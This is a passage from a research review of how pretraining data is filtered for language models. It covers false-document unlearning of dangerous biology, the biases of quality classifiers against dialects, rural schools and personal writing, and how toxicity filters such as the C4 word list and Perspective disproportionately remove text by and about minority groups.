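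Claims that contradicted basic knowledge held up less well. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but correctly called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Its answers in either setting alone were therefore poor evidence of what it had learned. The experiment also does not show whether even the plausible beliefs would survive post-training, because the team added them afterwards.

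O'Brien and colleagues hoped to strengthen their biology filter with false documents, since a model trained on falsehoods about dangerous biology might be harder to retrain than one that had learned nothing about it. Anthropic researchers had already reported a successful small-scale trial of such documents. The team had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the WMDP papers in two ways. One version contained errors that a non-expert wouldn't notice. The other changed the text radically and repeatedly added school-level cell biology. The team mixed these documents into the midtraining data.

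The false documents slightly slowed the models' learning on multiple-choice questions during fine-tuning attacks, but on the other tests they were more likely to raise scores than to lower them. The models already lacked much of the true knowledge because of the filter, so the experiment mainly tested whether adding falsehoods gives more protection than filtering alone.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest two reasons for the failure. The documents may have made the models familiar enough with biology to guess better on the tests, without teaching them any correct facts. And because Claude rewrote each paper separately, the documents may not have formed a coherent set of false beliefs.

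Slocum and colleagues' method supports the second explanation. They used 40,000 documents to teach a single claim, all based on the same description, and found that variety among the documents mattered. O'Brien and colleagues had fewer papers than that for a whole field, and two rewritten papers about the same virus could easily contradict each other. Some true statements may also have survived the rewriting, especially in the version with subtle errors.

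A better-planned set of documents might work, but unlike deletion, it could leave a student who asked the model about a virus with a confident wrong answer instead of a response that the model lacks the information.

### Selecting text for accuracy

Few researchers have filtered pretraining text by factual accuracy or source reliability and then measured truthfulness after post-training, so improved truthfulness is the least tested of the benefits claimed for curation. Ordinary quality filters are a poor substitute for such filtering because their scores don't correlate with factual accuracy. Longpre and colleagues improved question answering with a mild quality filter, but question answering measures a model's knowledge more than its tendency to repeat myths.

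The closest experiment concerns fine-tuning. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) compares training on reference documents with training on text the model wrote itself, such as biographies, after different filters have removed incorrect claims. It finds that filtering by the model's internal beliefs can improve factuality. One possible reason is that a model trained to state facts it hasn't learned may also learn to make unfounded statements. If that holds more widely, the most accurate data isn't always the best for making a model truthful.

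Developers might also use source reliability by keeping each page's source next to its text, so that the model learns how much weight to give the page. Slocum and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that, when training texts conflict, models favour the claim that appears more often or seems to come from a more trustworthy source. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) found that models similarly favour documents in a prompt that come from sources with a more credible reputation. But apparent authority can also mislead models. In Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, leading models repeated false medical claims placed in realistic hospital notes.

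A filter for factual accuracy would also have to distinguish between stating a falsehood and discussing one. A page that debunks a myth usually repeats it, and novels contain many statements that aren't true. In tests by Lin and colleagues, GPT-3 generated the claim that all AIs follow the Three Laws of Robotics, which come from Isaac Asimov's fiction. Labelling Asimov's stories as fiction might prevent this mistake, and would be better than deleting them.

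Even a perfect filter would need a standard of truth. TruthfulQA counts a claim as false if it is true only within a belief system, and gives the example of a statement about the personalities of Libras. Few scientists would object to applying this rule to astrology, but a filter that applied it to the whole web would also remove much religious writing.

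## Whose writing quality classifiers prefer

Developers usually filter pretraining text for quality rather than truth. They can't measure quality directly, so they use a proxy. For GPT-3, OpenAI used resemblance to a reference set of books, Wikipedia articles and web pages that it took as examples of good writing. The web pages came from WebText, a collection of pages linked from Reddit posts with at least three upvotes.

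Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) built FineWeb-Edu, described in *The FineWeb Datasets*, by filtering 15 trillion tokens of web text down to the 1.3 trillion that a small classifier rated as highly educational. They trained the classifier to reproduce the scores from 0 to 5 that a much larger Llama model had given to sample pages.

The developers of DCLM chose among several quality filters by comparing the benchmark scores of models trained on the filtered text (*DataComp-LM*, 2024). The classifier they chose was trained on 200,000 examples of good text. Half were synthetic instructions and answers for AI assistants, and half were popular answers from the Reddit forum that Olmo 3 later used too. The developers kept the 10% of pages that the classifier scored highest.

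These definitions can lead classifiers to rate the same page in opposite ways. Classifiers trained on Reddit-linked pages give news sites high scores because so many of those links lead to news. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) suggests that DCLM's classifier may have learned to mark news articles as low quality, because its examples of high-quality text are mostly questions and answers.

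### The GPT-3 sampling rule

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, gives the filter's rule in an appendix. For a document with the score *s*, the program draws a random number from a Pareto distribution, in which small numbers are common and large ones rare, and keeps the document if the number is greater than 1 − *s*. In the version of the distribution that OpenAI used, the chance of drawing a number above *x* is (1 + *x*)^−α, so

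*P*(kept) = (2 − *s*)^−α.

OpenAI set the constant α to 9, which gives these results:

| Score | Chance of keeping the document |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100% |
| 0.9 | 42% |
| 0.7 | 9.4% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% |
| 0 | 0.2% |

OpenAI's quality filter for GPT-3 was 16 times as likely to keep a document with a score of 0.9 as one with a score of 0.5. OpenAI used a random draw instead of a fixed threshold so that the data would still include some documents unlike the reference set. It drew from a Pareto distribution with a shape parameter of 9, chosen to match the spread of scores the classifier gave to WebText.

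The constant greatly affects how much text the rule keeps. *The Pile* (2021) applied the same rule to Common Crawl with a constant of 3 and kept 24% of the text. With a constant of 9, it would have kept 6%.

### A test on school newspapers

In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt this classifier from OpenAI's description to examine whose writing it favours. They used public substitutes for the reference texts, and their copy distinguished reference text from ordinary web text with 91.7% accuracy.

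They also needed a large body of similar writing from identifiable places, so they collected 910,000 articles from the websites of 1,410 US high school newspapers and matched the schools to census and education records. The classifier generally gave these articles lower scores than professional news. A graduating student's farewell, which recommended coffee and handing in homework on time, scored 0.001. An article about Nike's advertising campaign with the American football player Colin Kaepernick scored 0.99. GPT-3's rule would keep the farewell 0.2% of the time and the Nike article 91% of the time.

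The team then ran a regression on 968 schools to estimate how each feature of a school or its area relates to the average score of its articles, holding the other features constant. The table applies their estimates to some large differences between schools.

| Difference between two otherwise similar schools | Difference in average score |
|---|---|
| Entirely urban county instead of entirely rural | +6.9 points |
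| Share of local adults with degrees 40 points higher | +2.4 points |
| Local home values eight times as high | +3.0 points |
| Four times as many students | +1.2 points |
| Public school instead of private | +1.5 points |

Each effect is modest, but the first three together add about 12 points, enough to raise an article's score from 0.30 to 0.42. GPT-3's rule would keep the higher-scoring article about twice as often, though still only 1.6% of the time. The filter would exclude most student journalism wherever it came from, and rural and poorer areas would lose the most.

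Together, the features explain only 14% of the variation between schools, and some are hard to separate. When the team added the Republican share of the 2016 presidential vote, that share had a strong negative association with scores, and the estimates for rural location and home values were no longer statistically significant. The team considers wealth and geography more plausible causes of differences in students' writing than their parents' politics. When the team added the schools' racial make-up instead, the shares of Black and Hispanic students had no significant association with scores.

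The school comparison also doesn't control for subject matter, which has a much larger effect. In a separate analysis of 10,000 opinion pieces, articles about Donald Trump and the election scored 35 points higher than articles about food, and articles about sport scored 25 points higher. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by 5 points. Part of the advantage of wealthy urban schools may therefore come from their students writing more about national politics and less about school events. Articles from other schools would still be excluded, but a developer could reduce this by ranking articles within each subject, as the Olmo team did.

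Gururangan and colleagues compared the filter's scores with three other standards of quality to test one possible defence of it, that it picks out better writing, which wealthier schools have more means to teach. The scores did not differ significantly between news sites that fact-checkers rate as reliable and sites they rate as unreliable. One article claiming that the German government was starving unvaccinated people to death scored 0.93.

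They also scored 12,100 essays from TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. The filter's scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with the examiners' marks and depended far more on the essay question. Essays on whether advertisements exaggerate averaged 0.74, and those on whether to travel with a tour group averaged 0.05. Among books that had won a Pulitzer Prize, poetry and plays scored lower than non-fiction and novels. They even scored lower than a collection of self-published fiction.

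### What a language ideology is

Gururangan and colleagues conclude that the filter encodes a language ideology, which is sociolinguists' term for common, often unspoken beliefs about language that people use to justify how society treats different ways of speaking and writing. One example is the belief that one dialect is correct and the others are careless versions of it. The filter treats the language of news sites and encyclopedias as more valuable than that of people writing about their own lives, even if nobody at OpenAI held that view.

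The reference texts came from a narrow group. In a public copy of WebText, 1% of the websites supplied 75% of the documents, and the largest sources were the BBC and *The Guardian*. Surveys from 2016 found that 71% of Reddit users were men and 59% were aged 18 to 29. A classifier trained on such text applies the preferences of those users and editors to the rest of the web.

Gururangan and colleagues argue that building a corpus always means adopting some language ideology, and that no corpus suits every purpose. They ask developers to document and justify what they include. *Dolma* (2024), which describes an open dataset from the Allen Institute for AI, accepts the point and calls its own filtering criteria "inherently ideological". Developers therefore have to choose what to include, but not every choice is equally doubtful. Hardly anyone would defend keeping millions of copies of a cookie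 notice, but a filter that removes a student's account of her last year at school discards text with obvious value to somebody.

### Ten filters on ten million websites

School newspapers are an unusual kind of text, and the GPT-3 filter is one of many. Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) studied the wider web in *AboutMe*, using the "about" pages where people and organisations describe themselves. From 10.3 million websites, they extracted each site's main subject, likely country and, for individuals, roles such as "designer" or "mother". They then ran ten filters on another page from each site.

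Five of the filters score pages by their similarity to a reference set. Four of these are classifiers, and the fifth measures how easily a small language model trained on Wikipedia can predict the page. A sixth filter uses rules from DeepMind's Gopher model to reject pages that are too short, too repetitive or lacking in common words such as "the". The other four filters identify English. The team removed the lowest-scoring tenth of pages where it could, and used Gopher's thresholds for the rules. Two of the language filters gave many pages tied scores, so the share they removed differed from a tenth.

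| Filter | Pages removed overall | Subject removed most | Role removed most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, books and Reddit-linked pages (GPT-3) | 10% | Homes, 21% | Home inspector, 33% |
| Reddit-linked pages (the Pile) | 10% | Real estate, 20% | Home inspector, 31% |
| Pages that Wikipedia cites (LLaMA) | 10% | Blogs, 21% | Quilter, 25% |
| Wikipedia classifier | 10% | Cleaning services, 22% | Wedding planner, 21% |
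| Wikipedia predictability | 10% | Women's fashion, 24% | Jewellery designer, 17% |
| Gopher rules | about 28% | Women's fashion, 47% | Jewellery designer, 42% |
| English: fastText | 10% | Women's fashion, 21% | Lighting designer, 19% |
| English: CLD2 | 5% | Equipment suppliers, 13% | Laureate, 13% |
| English: CLD3 | 10% | Women's fashion, 19% | Lighting designer, 24% |
| English: langdetect | 9% | Online shops, 11% | Production designer, 11% |

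The team also tried the opposite extreme, keeping only the top-scoring tenth of pages. The filter based on Reddit links then kept 43% of game developers' pages, and the GPT-3 version kept 38% of correspondents' pages. The Wikipedia classifier favoured composers, conductors and sopranos. The reference set explains the result in each case. Pages by people in more prestigious occupations scored slightly higher on all five reference-based filters. Pages that used more of their occupation's vocabulary generally scored higher still if the filter favoured that occupation, but no higher, or even lower, if it didn't.

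Many of the removed pages were shop listings or pages whose original content was probably pictures, so removing some of them may do a language model little harm. Every filter favoured individuals over organisations overall, although the team had expected the opposite because organisations can afford editors. Organisations' pages tended to be shorter and more repetitive.

Geography mattered most for the language filters. CLD2 was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page associated with Eastern Asia as one associated with Northern Europe. Some pages mixed English with another language, and the filters misclassified others because of unfamiliar names of people, places or products. Pages from Asia still had the lowest English scores after controls for subject and length. A country's wealth was not significantly related to its scores.

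The true losses are probably larger, because the study covers only pages that fastText had already rated as more likely English than not, so it leaves out any Singaporean page that failed that test. Real pipelines also apply several filters in a row, whereas Lucy and colleagues tested each one separately.

### Classifiers trained on a language model's ratings

A developer might try to avoid these biases by asking a language model to rate text on explicit criteria. In *QuRating*, Wettig, Gupta and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5 pairs of texts and asked which had the better writing style, contained more facts, needed more expertise or had more educational value. They then trained a smaller model on these choices to rate individual texts. The difference between two texts' ratings predicts how likely GPT-3.5 is to choose one over the other.

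GPT-3.5 was instructed to ignore a text's language, but the ratings of Wikipedia articles still favoured English. Some of the gap could reflect real differences in quality, since many other editions have shorter and less developed articles. The rater also gave high marks for educational value to some pages that were merely about schools and universities.

Wettig and colleagues then ran their method on the AboutMe websites, sampling a tenth of the pages and giving higher-rated pages better odds. Selection for educational value kept 16% of pages about research and universities but 6% of those about women's fashion. Selection for required expertise kept 22% of pages by postdoctoral fellows and 6% of those by people who called themselves "mommy". Regional differences were small. Selection for educational value kept 8% of pages from Eastern Asia, 9% from Southern Asia and 10% from North America.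 All these gaps grew much larger when the team took only the highest-rated pages, as many developers do.

These regional figures are the closest evidence here on world Englishes, such as Indian or Nigerian English, but they measure dialect poorly because a company in Mumbai may write its website in the same business English as one in London.

In a later audit of style, *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia while preserving their information. The average score from FineWeb-Edu's classifier rose from 1.19 to 1.49, with increases in all 26 subject areas. The rewriting had a larger effect on the scores of two NVIDIA classifiers. Depending on the classifier, it moved 5% to 7% of pages from below the usual threshold of 3 to above it. Rewriting may also make a page clearer,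 so the increase is not necessarily all bias. Even so, people who write like an encyclopedia have a better chance of getting their writing into the training data than people who present the same facts in another style.

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz traced part of the problem to the language model that supplies the ratings. Three students scored each of 100 pages using FineWeb-Edu's instructions, and their scores averaged 0.77 points lower than Llama's. The 100 pages came from the ones whose scores had changed most after rewriting, so the gap may be smaller on ordinary pages.

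In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) searched 12 public datasets for African American Language, the rule-governed variety of English that many Black Americans speak. Their classifier, which estimates how closely a text matches this variety, identified it in 0.12% of documents in RefinedWeb and Dolma, 0.03% in FineWeb and 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu. They also tested 16 language, toxicity and quality filters, including some that use a language model's ratings. Thirteen scored web pages labelled as African American Language lower than pages labelled as White Mainstream English. Two of the three exceptions had Wikipedia in their reference sets, so a formal reference set doesn't always put the dialect at a disadvantage.

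The labels are a weak point in this evidence. Speakers of the dialect checked a sample of web pages and found its features in only 23% of those the search tool scored highest. Many of the others were lists of search terms and rappers' names. The filter tests used pages chosen with the same tool at a high threshold, so some of the pages the filters scored low may have been junk. The team also ran the filters on real transcripts, lyrics and tweets. Most filters favoured the transcripts, which are closest to everyday speech, but the team had no matching transcripts of mainstream English for comparison. Educational filtering probably removes the dialect, given its very low rate in FineWeb-Edu, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

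Developers are now applying these definitions to other languages. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) extends English classifiers to many languages and keeps the top 10% of pages in each, so Swahili pages are ranked only against other Swahili pages. For the less common languages, the researchers test the classifiers by checking whether synthetic encyclopedia-style text scores higher than ordinary web pages, but a classifier that only rewards encyclopedic style would also pass this test.

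### The engineers' reply

Developers use these filters because they improve model performance. Wettig and colleagues trained 1.3-billion-parameter models on 30 billion tokens each. Selecting text for educational value raised the average score on ten tasks from 44.9% to 46.7%, about as much as training on 50% more unselected text. Su, Kong and colleagues (2025), at NVIDIA, combined several classifiers and rewrote some of the text, which raised the MMLU score 5.6 points above DCLM's. Cheaper training also helps universities and small companies that could not otherwise build a competitive model. A developer with a fixed budget who trains on more shop listings has to train on less of other text.

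This is a good argument for selecting text, but a weaker one for discarding nearly everything below a high threshold. In the QuRating experiment, giving educational pages a higher chance of selection produced the same average score as taking only the top-rated pages. It also excluded far fewer people's writing and produced a model that was better at predicting ordinary text. *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (2021) tested GPT-3's filtering rule with different constants, keeping the amount of training text fixed, and found that very aggressive filtering made models worse at downstream tasks.

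Larger training runs also give developers reasons to keep more data. Su and colleagues point out that FineWeb-Edu and DCLM discard about 90% of their data, which leaves too little for the longest runs. Mohri and colleagues found that large models can eventually do best without a filter, though only at training budgets far beyond today's.

Some open datasets don't use quality classifiers. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) used URL blocklists, simple rules and deduplication, and reported that models trained on the result outperformed models trained on curated collections. Dolma's web text was also filtered with rules. Filtering this way requires no reference set, but the selection still isn't neutral. Both projects borrowed from the Gopher rules, which removed almost half of the pages about women's fashion in the AboutMe study. Language identification alone removed 62% of Dolma's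 web pages by size.

### Whether the benchmarks share the filters' preferences

The case for these filters depends on benchmark scores, so it matters whether the benchmarks and the filters favour the same kind of text. *Gaperon* (2025), a report on a family of French and English models, mixed benchmark questions with web documents and ranked them all with four quality classifiers. DCLM's classifier put every question from MMLU and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, in the top 5%. If some of those questions had leaked onto the web, a developer who kept only the top 5% of pages would make them about 20 times as common in the training data. The Gaperon team's own classifier did not noticeably favour the questions, so not all quality classifiers have this effect.

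Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, explain how the overlap can arise even without leaks. An ideal classifier trained on equal amounts of reference text and web text gives a document the score

*s* = *p*(reference) / (*p*(reference) + *p*(web)),

where each *p* is how common that kind of document is in the collection. Suppose personal stories make up 4% of both the reference set and the web. They score 0.5. Worked exam answers that make up 1% of the reference set and 0.1% of the web score 0.91, although the reference set contains four times as many personal stories. The classifier therefore penalises writing for being common on the web, even when its developers included plenty of such writing among their good examples.

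In the team's experiments with 350-million-parameter models, stricter filtering generally raised scores on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, but often made the models worse at predicting the reference set as a whole. For one reference set, the highest-scoring documents were also the closest to the ARC-Easy questions. Using ARC-Easy itself as the reference set raised ARC-Easy scores the most.

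Nait Saada and colleagues also conclude that these scores are closer to a measure of style or subject than of general quality. If the scores measured general quality, training on high-scoring text should make a model better even at predicting low-scoring text, because clean examples are easier to learn from. The team saw this effect when it compared clean documents with deliberately corrupted ones, but not when it compared documents with high and low classifier scores.

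The benchmarks, at least where they consist of exam questions, reward many of the qualities the filters select for. The gains are still useful, since many people want a model that can explain science or solve a mathematics problem, but such tests can't show what a model loses through filtering. Deas and colleagues note that the usual benchmarks are unlikely to contain African American Language, so a developer could remove all of it without seeing a lower score. The QuRating results suggest that the benchmarks may miss style too. Selecting text for good writing barely improved the average task score, so a developer guided by those tasks would have little reason to value good writing.

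The Olmo team ranks pages within each topic, using labels from *Organize the Web*. This partial remedy could restore the share of pages about homes or fashion, but the classifier would still favour certain styles within each topic, and the team also tuned the topic shares to benchmarks.

The audits of websites and school newspapers counted what filters keep and remove, but did not train models on the filtered text. They are good evidence about whose writing is missing, but only indirect evidence about what a model fails to learn or how its behaviour changes. A better test of those effects would train matched models on filtered and unfiltered text, then measure how well they perform on dialects, practical trades and personal writing.

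## Whose speech harm filters remove, and what that does to the model

Developers use harm filters to remove abuse and pornography, but the filters also remove harmless writing, and some groups lose more of it than others. A word list flags a word whatever the writer means by it, so it catches medical terms and reclaimed slurs. A classifier learns from examples labelled by people who may read an unfamiliar dialect as rude.

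### The C4 word list

C4's developers removed every page that contained any entry from a "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words". The list was originally made to keep such words out of a search engine's suggestions. It includes "sex" and "porn" as well as slurs, so the rule removes pages of safe-sex advice along with pornography.

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared C4 with a version made without the list. The list had reduced the number of pages from 395 million to 365 million (8%) and the number of tokens by 21%, so the removed pages were, on average, more than three times as long as the ones that stayed. Long pages are more likely to be removed because they have more chances to contain a listed word, and a single match is enough.

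The team sorted 100,000 of the removed pages into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 16 groups, containing 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others dealt with science, medicine, law or politics.

To find out which identities the list affected most, the team searched for 22 sets of terms for gender, sexual orientation, race and religion. It measured how closely each was tied to removal by

*PMI* = log [ *p*(mentioned and removed) / (*p*(mentioned) × *p*(removed)) ],

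which is zero when a mention makes no difference to a page's chance of removal and positive when it raises that chance. Terms for sexual orientation, such as "lesbian", "gay" and "bisexual", had the highest values. This ranks the terms but doesn't give the share of pages lost. When the team read a sample of 50 removed pages, 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. Several were about same-sex marriage or dating. The list was thus right about most of these pages by its own standard, but it also removed a good deal of ordinary writing about gay people's lives.

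For dialect, the team did calculate removal rates:

| Variety of English | Pages removed by the list | Share of C4 afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| African American | 42% | 0.07% |
| Hispanic-aligned | 32% | 0.09% |
| White-aligned | 6.2% | 97.8% |
| Other | 7.2% | about 2% |

The gap is large, but some of it may come from how the team identified dialects. It used a model trained on tweets and US census data, and some of the words that mark a text as African American English, such as "ass", are also on the list. A page full of such words, even a pornographic one, is more likely to count as African American English and certain to be removed. Working back from these figures, the dialect was also rare to begin with, at about 0.11% of pages before the list removed any.

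### Annotators who read a dialect as rude

Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, looked for the same bias in the data used to train classifiers. They studied two collections of about 25,000 and 100,000 tweets, which crowdworkers had labelled for other researchers. Tweets more likely to be in African American English were also more likely to be labelled "offensive" in the smaller collection (a correlation of 0.42) and "abusive" in the larger one (0.35).

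They then trained a classifier on each collection and counted its mistakes on tweets it hadn't seen.

| Classifier's mistake | African American English | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller collection: wrongly calls a tweet offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Larger collection: wrongly calls a tweet abusive | 26.0% | 4.5% |
| Smaller collection: misses an offensive or hateful tweet | 1.1% | 7.9% |
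| Larger collection: misses a hateful, abusive or spam tweet | 4.2% | 30.5% |

Compared with its treatment of white-aligned English, a filter built on either classifier would remove harmless text in African American English far more often and let through harmful text less often. These error rates are measured against the crowdworkers' labels, so if the workers were too quick to call African American English offensive, its true rate of false alarms would be even higher.

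The same problem affects Perspective, the tool that Longpre and colleagues used to filter C4. It gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" a score of 95%, though the second sentence means the same thing in the dialect and its speakers don't find it rude.

To test whether annotators' ignorance of the dialect was partly to blame, Sap and colleagues asked crowdworkers to rate 1,351 tweets. Workers who saw only the text judged that a tweet in African American English could offend someone in 42.5% of their ratings. That share fell to 33.1% among workers told the tweet's likely dialect, and to 30.1% among those asked to consider the author's likely race. The workers may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced, and three quarters of them were white. But the tweets' wording was the same in every condition, so the labels depended on more than the text.

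Toxicity ratings also vary with annotators' own beliefs. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a review of this research, describes a later study in which annotators with more racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. It also cites a study that found racial bias in classifiers trained on each of five Twitter datasets.

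Some bias would remain even with better-informed annotators. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) point out in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* that many abusive comments target minorities. Words such as "gay" and "Muslim" are therefore more common in the toxic examples than in the harmless ones, and a classifier can learn to treat the words themselves as signs of abuse, even if every label is correct.

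### Seven filters on the same pages

Most of this evidence concerns one filter or one set of labels at a time. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026) compared seven filters on five samples from a 2024 Common Crawl snapshot, each with about 103,000 English pages. They identified the people named in each sample, looked up their gender and origin in the public database Wikidata, and counted how many mentions of them each filter removed. Their "post-colonial" group includes ethnic minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans.

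| Mentions removed | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 word list | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| HateBase slur list | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Perspective | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| fastText classifier (Dolma) | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| profanity-check (the Pile) | 0.21% | 0.89% | 0.22% | 0.52% |
| Quality: like Wikipedia | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |
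| Quality: like Reddit-linked pages | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

Women generally lost more mentions than men to the five harm filters, and Western women usually lost the most, but the effect on women's overall share of mentions was small. By these figures, women made up 21.5% of the people mentioned before filtering and 21.2% after the C4 word list was applied. The quality filters increased women's share, and the one based on Reddit-linked pages would raise it to almost 25%. A developer who used both kinds of filter could end up with a higher proportion of women than in the original pages.

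Part of the difference between men and women comes from pornography. "Pornographic actor" was the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions the harm filters removed, but wasn't among the top five in the full samples. The developer may want those mentions removed. Other matches are harder to defend. The most frequent ones included "dick", which is also a man's name, for the C4 list and "married to" for the HateBase list.

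The filters also flagged different sentences as harmful. The fastText classifier flagged 2,649 sentences and profanity-check flagged 2,155, but profanity-check flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that fastText did. Perspective flagged just 459, most of which the other two also flagged. A developer's choice of filter therefore determines much of what is left out of the training data, even when all the filters are meant to remove toxic text.

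Quality filters did not substitute for harm filters. The one based on Wikipedia removed 15% of all sentences but only about a tenth of those the harm filters had flagged. The one based on Reddit-linked pages removed 45% of all sentences but only 31% of the flagged ones. Both therefore left a slightly higher concentration of flagged text, which fits Longpre and colleagues' finding that a quality filter led models to generate more toxic text.

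The study covers only people notable enough to have a Wikidata entry, so it is weak evidence about everyone else. In a follow-up, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) took sentences that at least one of four filters had flagged and searched them for words that describe a person's gender or origin. The C4 word list accounted for 76.8% of the flagged sentences mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people, meaning people who are not transgender. The calculation leaves out sentences that no filter flagged, so these percentages don't show how likely a filter is to remove such a sentence from web data. The HateBase list accounted for a slightly larger share of the sentences mentioning cisgender people, since its slurs don't include words for transgender people.

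Two linguistics students then judged 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those a filter had flagged. The researchers chose many sentences because the automated systems disagreed on them, so the filters' error rate on ordinary flagged text could be lower. The students disagreed on 15% of the sentences.

### Whether newer classifiers would help

Mendu and colleagues argue that a classifier such as their HarmFormer can avoid many of these mistakes by putting pages that only discuss a harm in a separate category. A word list might remove such a page just for mentioning self-harm. They also give HarmFormer up to 1,024 tokens at a time, because a sentence that looks harmful alone may be harmless in context.

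This should help with clinical and educational writing, but the evidence on whether it makes fewer mistakes is mixed. On OpenAI's public set of moderation examples, HarmFormer caught 84% of the toxic texts, while Perspective caught 55%. But 36% of the texts HarmFormer flagged were harmless, twice Perspective's 18%. A developer who replaced Perspective with HarmFormer would catch more abuse and might also remove more harmless writing.

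It is also unclear whether the extra category helps with dialect. Mendu and colleagues did not compare error rates across dialects or social groups, and they acknowledge that their categories don't cover culture-specific sensitivities. HarmFormer's weakness on hate and violence is also a concern, because reclaimed slurs are most likely to cause errors there. It was trained on labels produced by GPT-4o, so it may have inherited that model's criteria for what sounds hateful.

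### Whether a biased filter makes a biased model

Removing a group's writing doesn't necessarily make a model worse at handling it, since the model might learn enough from the remaining pages. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind tested this most directly in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021). They trained 1.4-billion-parameter models on C4 after using Perspective to remove every document above a chosen score. They then gave each model prompts from the web, generated 25 continuations per prompt, and counted how often at least one scored above 0.5 for toxicity.

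| Documents removed | Data kept | Toxic output, harmless prompts | Toxic output, toxic prompts | Loss, least toxic web text | Loss, most toxic web text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 44% | 87% | 2.30 | 2.62 |
| Above 0.2 | 85% | 28% | 63% | 2.33 | 3.16 |
| Above 0.1 | 57% | 20% | 56% | 2.32 | 3.28 |
| Above 0.05 | 22% | 17% | 41% | 2.47 | 3.52 |

Filtering reduced toxic output, and removing 15% of the documents achieved more than half of the total reduction. Human raters also found the filtered models less toxic, which is a useful check because Perspective had both filtered the training data and scored the output.

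The filter made the models worse at predicting text about and by some groups. On sentences from Wikipedia, the original model predicted text about female and male actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412. Filtering raised the loss more for text about the women. The loss also rose more for text about African, Asian and Hispanic Americans than for text about European Americans. It rose most for text about Hispanic Americans, which the original model had predicted better than text about any other group, so this weakness came from the filter.

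Filtering widened an existing gap between dialects. The original model had a loss of 5.53 on tweets in African American English and 4.77 on tweets in white-aligned English, equivalent to choosing among about 250 and 120 equally likely next tokens, respectively. That model had learned from C4, from which the word list had already removed many pages in African American English, so the experiment measures only the additional damage from a second filter.

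The thresholds were far stricter than the 0.7 to 0.9 that Welbl and colleagues say moderators would normally use. They also note that Perspective's developers concentrate on reducing bias at higher scores. A developer who removed only the most toxic pages might do much less damage.

The strictest filter also left the model with much less text, and no comparison model was trained on an equally small random sample. A shortage of data could itself hurt performance on rare dialects more than on common ones. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* did include such a control and found that removing toxic text reduces social bias. That finding is compatible with Welbl's result, because a model may repeat fewer stereotypes about a group and still be worse at predicting how its members write.

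The filter also benefited speakers of African American English. Human raters' average toxicity score for continuations of tweets in the dialect fell from 0.11 to 0.02 with the filter. For white-aligned tweets, the score fell from 0.10 to 0.04. Perspective still scored the filtered model's continuations of African American English tweets as more toxic than those of white-aligned tweets, but the human raters did not.

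Perspective's toxicity scores became less reliable as the models became less toxic. Among continuations that scored above 0.5, the share containing the word "gay" rose from 4.1% with the original model to 30.2% with the most strictly filtered one. One researcher read 50 of these texts and judged about a third to be false alarms, another third unclear and the rest toxic. With further filtering of the output, a description of a pale ale with "a hint of spiciness" scored 0.90, probably because "spiciness" begins with the letters of an ethnic slur. A developer who kept filtering until such scores reached zero would mostly be removing harmless text.

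Filtering also made it slightly harder to detect toxicity from the model's internal activity, as one would expect from Li and colleagues' 4chan experiment.

### What the loss can miss

Welbl and colleagues warn that a small rise in loss doesn't prove that a filter is unbiased, and they show why for filters applied to a model's output. Suppose the filter accepts a text it dislikes with a probability of ε, and otherwise makes the model try again. For a document of *n* tokens, the loss per token can rise by at most

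−ln(ε) / *n*.

If the filter accepts such a text only once in 100 million attempts, the loss on a 500-token article rises by no more than 18.4 / 500, or about 0.04. A filter that blocked almost every text mentioning women would therefore hardly affect this measure. The bound applies to output filters, but a model trained to imitate the filtered output perfectly would have the same small rise in loss and the same bias. A small gap between groups is therefore only weak evidence that there is no problem, though a large gap is good evidence of one.

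Xu and colleagues checked the quality of generated text as well as the loss, although they detoxified a finished GPT-2 model instead of filtering its pretraining data. Of the four methods they tried, further training on harmless comments is the closest to data filtering. To compare dialects more fairly, they used harmless tweets in African American English and versions of the same tweets in white-aligned English.

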